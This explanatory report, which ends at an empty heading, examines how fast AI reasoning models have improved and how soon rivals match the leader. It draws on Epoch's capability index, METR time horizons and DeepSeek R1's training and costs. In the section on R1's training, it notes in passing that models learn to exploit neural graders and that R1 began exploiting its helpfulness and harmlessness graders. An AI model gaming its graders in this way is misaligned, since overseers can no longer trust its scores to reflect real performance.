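# How long can any developer stay ahead in AI reasoning models?

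## What is a reasoning model, and what would count as a lasting lead?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and other companies followed within months. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that developers of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Since rivals have matched each advance so soon, many people conclude that no developer can keep a lead of a few years. Whether they are right depends partly on what "ahead" means, and people use the word in several ways.

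Building a reasoning model starts with pretraining. The developer adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well which piece of text comes next in a very large body of writing. The resulting model writes fluently and holds a great deal of knowledge, but it tends to answer hard problems straight away. A Stanford lecture (2026) traces the first remedy to 2022, when Wei and colleagues prompted models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer also helped, raising the Minerva model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, though the gain flattened out before 100 samples.

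Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks goes further, because it changes the model itself. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, and training adjusts its parameters towards the attempts that succeed. For example, the problem might be to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6. A hasty attempt might add the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6 and stop at 41. A longer chain of thought might then subtract the eight multiples of 12, which were counted twice, to get 33. A program checks only the final number, so nobody has to grade the steps. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts, the number that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used per question for its R1-Zero model, and five of them end in 33. Training then makes chains like those five slightly more likely. Over a great many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers,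 such as checking a sum or abandoning an approach that has stalled, become common. In R1-Zero's training, accuracy and response length rose together.

More computing power also helps after training, when a model is answering a question. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. It reached 83% by taking the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. According to the essay *o1: a technical primer*, developers already knew how to use more computing power in training to get better predictions, and could now use more at the time of use to get better decisions.

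The method works best where answers are easy to verify, as Bengio and colleagues note, and OpenAI's evaluators did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks. A lead in mathematics or programming therefore may not extend to other tasks. Developers have also shifted computing power towards the later stages of training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% by late 2026. This is an outsider's estimate of private figures. OpenAI decided from the start to hide o1's raw chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

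### One scale for many models

The frontier is the highest capability reached by any publicly known model at a given date. Some models near the frontier are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service.

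Saying how far one model is from the frontier takes a common measure. Single tests serve badly, because models soon score near 100% on them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the basic version, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current one. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark, or standard test, has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

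1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. Epoch fits all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using only the scores, not release dates, developers or compute. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, is at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is at 150. Epoch gives a 90% interval around every other model's capability score.

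Only differences between scores on this scale are meaningful, and scores can shift slightly whenever Epoch refits them to new data. A more serious limit is that no single number captures capability cleanly, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on a multimodal one. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that such tuning raises the scores of open-weight models more, in which case the index understates how far they trail.

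A lead can be measured in time or in capability. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in their measured capability on the same date. For example, Epoch AI gives a score of 157.3 to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first model to pass that level, on 5 March, with a score of 158.6, so the lag was a little over four months. By July the highest score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the gap was about five points. Both figures are uncertain. The interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which allows a lag of anywhere from under three months to about seven, even with every other model held at its central score.

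A competitive window is the period in which a developer has a capability that no rival can match. It closes when the first rival matches that capability, even if others take longer. GPT-5.4 Pro's window opened on 5 March and closed about three months later, on 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 reached the same level. Moonshot had still not reached that level in July.

### Four leads that people confuse

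The narrowest lead is one developer's lead over its nearest rival. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, topped the ECI for about a year. Since then, the top place has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* of July 2026. A developer can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models, however, by replacing its own top model with a better one. On Epoch's scores, four OpenAI models in a row, from o3 to GPT-5 Pro, held the top place between April and November 2025. Other composite rankings show similar turnover. In November 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

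Closed models lead open-weight ones, and the length of that lead determines how soon a capability passes out of its developers' control. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. For cyber capabilities alone, it found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

Another lead is that of the United States over China. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Reports often treat this as the same as the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, because Chinese companies release the weights of most of their best models. For instance, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* drew its headline from a study of open-weight models by the UK's AI Security Institute.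 But the two leads are distinct, because OpenAI has also published open-weight models, and a closed Chinese model would count towards China's position even though people couldn't download it.

The American record also shows that "lasting" has two meanings. The United States has stayed in front for more than three years, while China has typically reached each American level after seven months. A government that only wants to stay in front needs a margin of a few months, provided it keeps renewing it. A plan that depends on nobody else having some dangerous capability for years requires a lag of years, and that is the kind of lead in dispute here. People in the industry recently believed the United States had such a lead. In July 2024, two months before the first reasoning model, a writer for Fortune (2024) left a Shanghai AI conference agreeing with Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, that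 China was at least two years behind in generative AI. On Epoch's index, the lag has never exceeded 14 months.

Developers' unreleased models may also be ahead of everything public. When OpenAI announced o1, the full model scored 74.4% on the AIME, while the version customers could use scored 44.6%. The full model came out three months later. Such differences can now last longer. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. An index of released models doesn't measure this lead. But adding the leader's whole release delay to its public lead would overstate how far ahead it is, because rivals have unreleased models too.

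An advantage in resources becomes a capability lead only when it results in a model that others cannot match. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. She argues that they confuse model capability with talent, electricity, data and commercial adoption. Compute arguably matters more than these. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, holds that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a figure of roughly 16 times. An advantage of either size could produce a longer lag in future.

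### The claim as an argument

The boldest version of the claim has the lead disappearing altogether. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the company AiEnsured, told NDTV in July 2026 that what had taken ten months now took four, and "soon there won't be a gap at all". The AI Security Institute's estimates had indeed fallen, from six to ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven. A line through two such ranges is thin support for a forecast of zero. The more modest and more common version goes like this:

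1. The capability of reasoning models rises quickly.
2. Advances spread quickly, so that rivals reach each new level within months.
3. Therefore a lead of a few years is unrealistic for any developer.

The first step needs measurements on one scale over several years, and some evidence that higher scores go with more useful work. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The second step needs dated cases of followers reaching the leader's level on the same measure, and an explanation of how they do it, since past lags are a guide to future ones only if their causes persist. One fact in favour of the second step is that companies with much less compute have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax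 and Zhipu AI combined, according to Ho (2026) in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. But the causes may be changing. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that tighter rules on renting chips, together with defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), could stretch the Chinese lag to nine months.

The first step does not establish the conclusion by itself. If the frontier rises by r points a year and a follower reaches each level L years after the leader, the capability gap is r × L. At 14 points a year, a lag of seven months means a gap of about 8 points. If the frontier rises twice as fast and the follower still arrives seven months later, the gap doubles to 16 points but the lag does not change. If the frontier rises at that doubled rate while the follower learns nothing from the leader and continues at 14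 points a year, the lag grows to more than 21 months after three years. A lag shortens only when the follower covers a stretch of the scale in less time than the leader took, and a faster leader does not guarantee that.

How long a lead lasts therefore depends mostly on how advances spread. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from American work through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. The second figure is uncertain because nobody has observed that situation. If it is about right, following closely halves the lag, but without it China would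 still be little more than a year behind.

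## How fast have reasoning models improved?

The ECI makes it possible to compare the frontier's pace before and after reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the ten models that set a record among those without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fits another to the 13 reasoning models that set a record, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The slopes of these lines give the 14 points a year for reasoning models and the 6 for the others. Fourteen points is roughly the distance from o1 to GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released a little under 14 months later. On Epoch's scores of 1 September 2026, these reasoning models set the records:

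| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
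| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

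Two more models passed Claude Fable 5 in September. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. The second score is within a point of what the line would have predicted for the frontier that month. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. The line would have predicted about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. The jump looks unusually large, but some of the eight points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may come from a new method that changed the scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a new statistical model for the index on 4 November, and Globaia's chart now has GPT-4 at 122, where Epoch's September table had 126.

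Comparing 14 points a year with 6 probably overstates the effect of reasoning training. GPT-4 was exceptional when it came out, and a year later Claude 3 Opus had raised the record by only 0.3 points. In almost exactly one year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, models without reasoning training gained 11 points. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives April 2024 as the best estimate for the change of pace, which is five months before the first reasoning model. The scores of these older models are uncertain by several points, so the date and the 11-point gain are uncertain too, but progress may already have been speeding up when o1 arrived.

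### Scores on single benchmarks

Progress on a single benchmark can look much more sudden. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) put the best score at about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. Epoch has since corrected the problems and cut the set to 43, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable. On the corrected set, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (The Decoder). GPT-6 Astra then reached 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The number of problems solved rose from about 32 to 42 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were released less than five months apart.

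Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored below 10% on Tier 4. Yet on Epoch's index it is only 12.5 points behind Claude Fable 5, or less than a year's progress at the usual rate. The two measures are compatible because a benchmark's scores change fastest when models' capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. Steady progress can therefore raise a score from near zero to near 100% within months, so a rapid rise on one benchmark is weak evidence that progress in general has sped up.

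Scores have also risen on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, in which a model must infer the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. Globaia reports that the best score on the original version has risen from 18% to 98.5%. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reported that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 95% and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 90% on the harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and FrontierMath Tier 4 took 14 months to do so.

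Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Journal du Net found that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely test their models under identical conditions. In its own comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Two months later, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported 68.1% for the same model on the same version of the test. Different set-ups probably explain the gap. A difference of a few points between rival models may therefore mean nothing, but a rise from 10% to 88% clearly shows improvement.

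High scores also don't make a model as useful as a good employee. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in units that are easier to interpret. It first times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks to cover both weak and strong models. The tasks range from ones that take a person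 a few seconds to ones that take an expert a full working day.

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This is how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model worked. The model fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure is a poor guide to what someone could safely delegate. At an 80% success rate, the model's horizon was only 27 minutes.

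METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. The horizon grows about threefold a year at the first rate and more than tenfold at the second. Globaia gives an intermediate figure of 129 days, or just over four months, for the period since 2023. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date, since the estimates that leave out older models show faster growth.

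By April 2026, the longest horizon was about 17 hours, but METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has few of these. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Once a model succeeds at most of those, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. Even Claude Opus 4.5's estimate had an upper limit of over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. The time horizons are therefore good evidence of rapid progress up to early 2026, but they can't show whether the pace has changed since.

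### What produced the pace

Reasoning training improved models a great deal relative to the compute it used. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates for other benchmarks and for a pair of Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. Reasoning training probably increased the models' total training compute by less than 20%. Since training compute grows about fourfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of ordinary growth.

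Epoch attributes roughly equal parts of this gain to training and to the extra thinking that reasoning models write out before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking switched on. Developers and users pay for that extra text with every question. But reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined, and they improved little on tests of fiction writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken.

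Developers could then repeat the gain by scaling up, because they had spent so little on reinforcement learning at first. DeepSeek spent about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*. Leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model, so a company could multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times before the cost became a serious obstacle. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute in reasoning training for o3 as for o1, and released o3 only four months after o1.

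The compute used for reinforcement learning could not keep growing tenfold every three to five months. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs used over 10²⁶ in total, about 170 times as many. At tenfold growth every three to five months, reinforcement learning would reach that scale in seven to 11 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch expected this slowdown by 2026 and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow too.

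Epoch AI's forecast about compute seems to have been right, although the leading developers publish too little to check it directly. SemiAnalysis projects that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026. If so, that share can't double again, and further growth in post-training compute has to come mainly from a larger total. Epoch finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures are close to the rate Epoch predicted, though they include the cost of serving customers and so are only a rough guide to training.

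The expected slowdown in capability has not appeared. The frontier rose by 16 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch had said this was possible, since better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress, and slower growth in compute would then matter less.

There are still reasons to expect diminishing returns from reinforcement learning itself. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 hours of computing on AI chips and fitted S-shaped curves, which eventually level off, to the growth in performance from this kind of training. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. A 10,000-fold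 increase takes 16 months if reinforcement learning grows tenfold every four months, as it did from o1 to o3, but more than six and a half years if it grows fourfold a year. If Ord is right, more reinforcement learning alone can't explain most of the progress that continued through 2026. Longer chains of thought, better methods and AI help with research are more plausible sources.

### Steady progress or acceleration?

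The public record up to September 2026 fits a steady rate of improvement well. All 13 record-setting models in Epoch's table lie within about 2.2 points of a straight line, which is within the usual uncertainty in a single score. Shorter periods, viewed alone, can look like a slowdown or an acceleration. The frontier rose by only 9 or 10 points a year in the ten months from o1 to GPT-5 Pro, then by 18 points a year in the eight months from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5.

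Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including some that steepen continually, to the early part of four records of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. The records were the ECI, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), a mathematics index and an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Two separate straight lines predicted best on the first three, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. This favours a single change of pace over continual acceleration, but not decisively, because some of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures. One straight line was enough for WeirdML. That benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a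 year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change.

The strongest evidence for a recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there, with access to scores for unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Globaia gives the earlier and later rates as about 15 and 29 points a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump in 2026 with an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

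However, some of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with other developers, so its rate differs from the frontier's. In October 2025, its best public model was more than three points behind GPT-5 Pro on Epoch's index, and by June 2026 Anthropic was in front. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR thinks 1.4 could be too low if other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

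A one-off jump fits METR's data about as well as a self-reinforcing acceleration. The public index will be slow to show which is happening, because it includes Anthropic's models only after their release. The best-supported estimate of the public frontier's improvement is still 14 points a year, but the data behind it end before Claude Fable 5.2.

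## How quickly did rivals reproduce the first reasoning model?

The best-documented case of rivals reproducing an advance began when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, xAI and Anthropic had all released their own reasoning models. DeepSeek also published its method in detail, so outsiders can see what reproducing the advance took.

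### Five rivals in under six months

Rivals had two models to match, o1-preview and the much stronger full o1, which OpenAI released in December. The table gives the developers' own scores on the 2024 AIME and the GPQA Diamond science questions, with one attempt per problem.

| Model | Developer | Released | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 44.6% | 73.3% |
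| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 Nov 2024 | 52.5% | below o1-preview |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 Nov 2024 | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 Dec 2024 | 35.5% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Flash Thinking, second version | Google | 21 Jan 2025 | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 61.3% | 78.2% |

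DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online ten weeks after o1-preview. DeepSeek (2024) claimed only that the model matched o1-preview on the AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems, and that claim was fair. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the model was also slightly ahead on Codeforces programming contests but trailed on a second programming test, logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. One user quoted in *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* found it level with o1-preview on school competition mathematics but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

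Alibaba's QwQ, which anyone could download, showed the same pattern, beating o1-preview in mathematics and trailing it in science. It had only 32.5 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities*.

Google's first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was weaker than it first appeared. Albergotti (2024), in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model*, wrote that it used techniques pioneered in o1. Google published no benchmark scores with it, according to Neowin's *Google takes on OpenAI o1 series*, but the model immediately ranked first on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. *Gemini Thinks Faster* reports later figures in which this version scored well below o1-preview on both tests in the table. The second version came out 33 days after the first and more than doubled its AIME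 score.

DeepSeek-R1 was the first of these models to come close to the full o1 on a wide range of tests, and DeepSeek released its weights. It arrived four months after o1-preview but only five weeks after the December version of o1. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* compared R1 with the full o1 on 11 published scores. The full o1 was ahead on six, two of which came from the same programming contests. Its clearest advantage was on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where it scored 47% to R1's 30%.

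R1 fared worse against o1 in tests by outsiders. Epoch AI reports that it scored 53% on mock AIME papers, while o1 scored 73%. R1 also trailed by 14 points on questions about long stories and by nine on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. On the ECI, though, the two were close, at 139 and 141. One possible reason for the difference in mathematics is that R1 could have memorised answers to the 2024 AIME, which took place before the July 2024 cutoff of its pretraining data. DeepSeek removed text that matched test questions, but it acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since R1 also scored 78.8% on a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff.

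The last two rivals released their models in February. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than o1 on GPQA Diamond but well below it on the AIME. xAI claimed 93.3% on the 2025 AIME for Grok 3, but this score used the consensus of 64 attempts, so it isn't comparable with the single-attempt scores above.

### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so it takes little computation to run for its size. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned it into a reasoning model.

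DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without showing it any worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded each answer for a correct final result and separately for putting the reasoning and result in the required places. The team avoided using a second neural network as the grader because models in long training runs learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes.

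Training then compares the answers to a question with one another, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If a group of G answers earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far each update can move the model.

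Suppose four answers to the earlier question about multiples of 4 and 6 end in 33, 41, 41 and 25. Only 33 is correct, so the rewards, leaving aside the one for format, are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.6. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only about +0.6 and the wrong one about −1.7, so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

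The training therefore depends heavily on the base model. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start of training. A model with that chance of solving a given problem will succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 93% of the time. For a weaker model with a 1% chance, the figure is only 15%, so most of its attempts at that problem are wasted. Epoch AI therefore considers getting a good, cheap and fast base model to be most of the difficulty in making this training work.

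During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote more than five million answers, and its AIME score rose to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its chains of thought. R1-Zero's training did not need o1's hidden chains of thought, but DeepSeek may have had some indirect help from OpenAI. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add such material deliberately.

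R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages, again starting from V3-Base:

1. The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewrote them in a readable style with the help of human annotators and another model, and trained V3-Base to imitate them. The resulting model scored only 59.0% on the AIME.
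2. A round of reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for keeping to one language, raised the score to 74.0%.
3. The team sampled many answers from that model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks and trained V3-Base on the whole set, which brought the score to 78.1%.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded correct reasoning and also used neural networks to grade helpfulness and harmlessness. The team used the helpfulness and harmlessness grades only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because R1 began to exploit the graders if training went on for longer. The finished model scored 79.8%.

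R1 was barely better than R1-Zero in mathematics and slightly worse in science. The later training stages mainly improved its programming, raising its Codeforces rating from 1,444 to 2,029, and made it more pleasant to use. Its score on ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to users' questions, rose from 53.6 to 92.3.

### What the reproduction cost

DeepSeek later put the cost of R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of this, the later reinforcement learning for $82,000 and preparing training examples for $10,000. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about $1 million was more than three times too high. Epoch had assumed 65,536 answers per training step, but DeepSeek used 512.

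The published figure covers only the step from V3-Base to R1. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining V3-Base took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about $5.3 million at the same rental rate, so turning it into a reasoning model added only about 5.5% to that cost. Even the combined total excludes salaries, overheads and failed or preliminary experiments, such as the trial runs on a smaller model that preceded R1. The excluded costs can be large, since final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at three AI companies that Epoch AI examined, including MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

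Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. R1's training used 512 chips at a time. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for tighter controls on selling chips to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's efficiency. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. If V3 was also worse than the leading American models by a factor of two in effective compute, it would have been normal for it to cost one-eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier.

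R1 seems to have needed far less total compute than o1. Ho cites Epoch estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 estimate is speculative, since it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute after pretraining. Pretraining accounts for most of both estimates, so the tenfold difference reflects the base models and can't show whether DeepSeek's reasoning training was more efficient than OpenAI's.

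DeepSeek had also done much of the work before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. It had already developed GRPO, and it published an important part of V3's design in June 2024. The four months from o1-preview to R1 are therefore how long a well-prepared company needed for the last step. DeepSeek was further behind in pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that V3 trailed American models by about six months, and Amodei estimated seven to ten.

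### Two small reproductions

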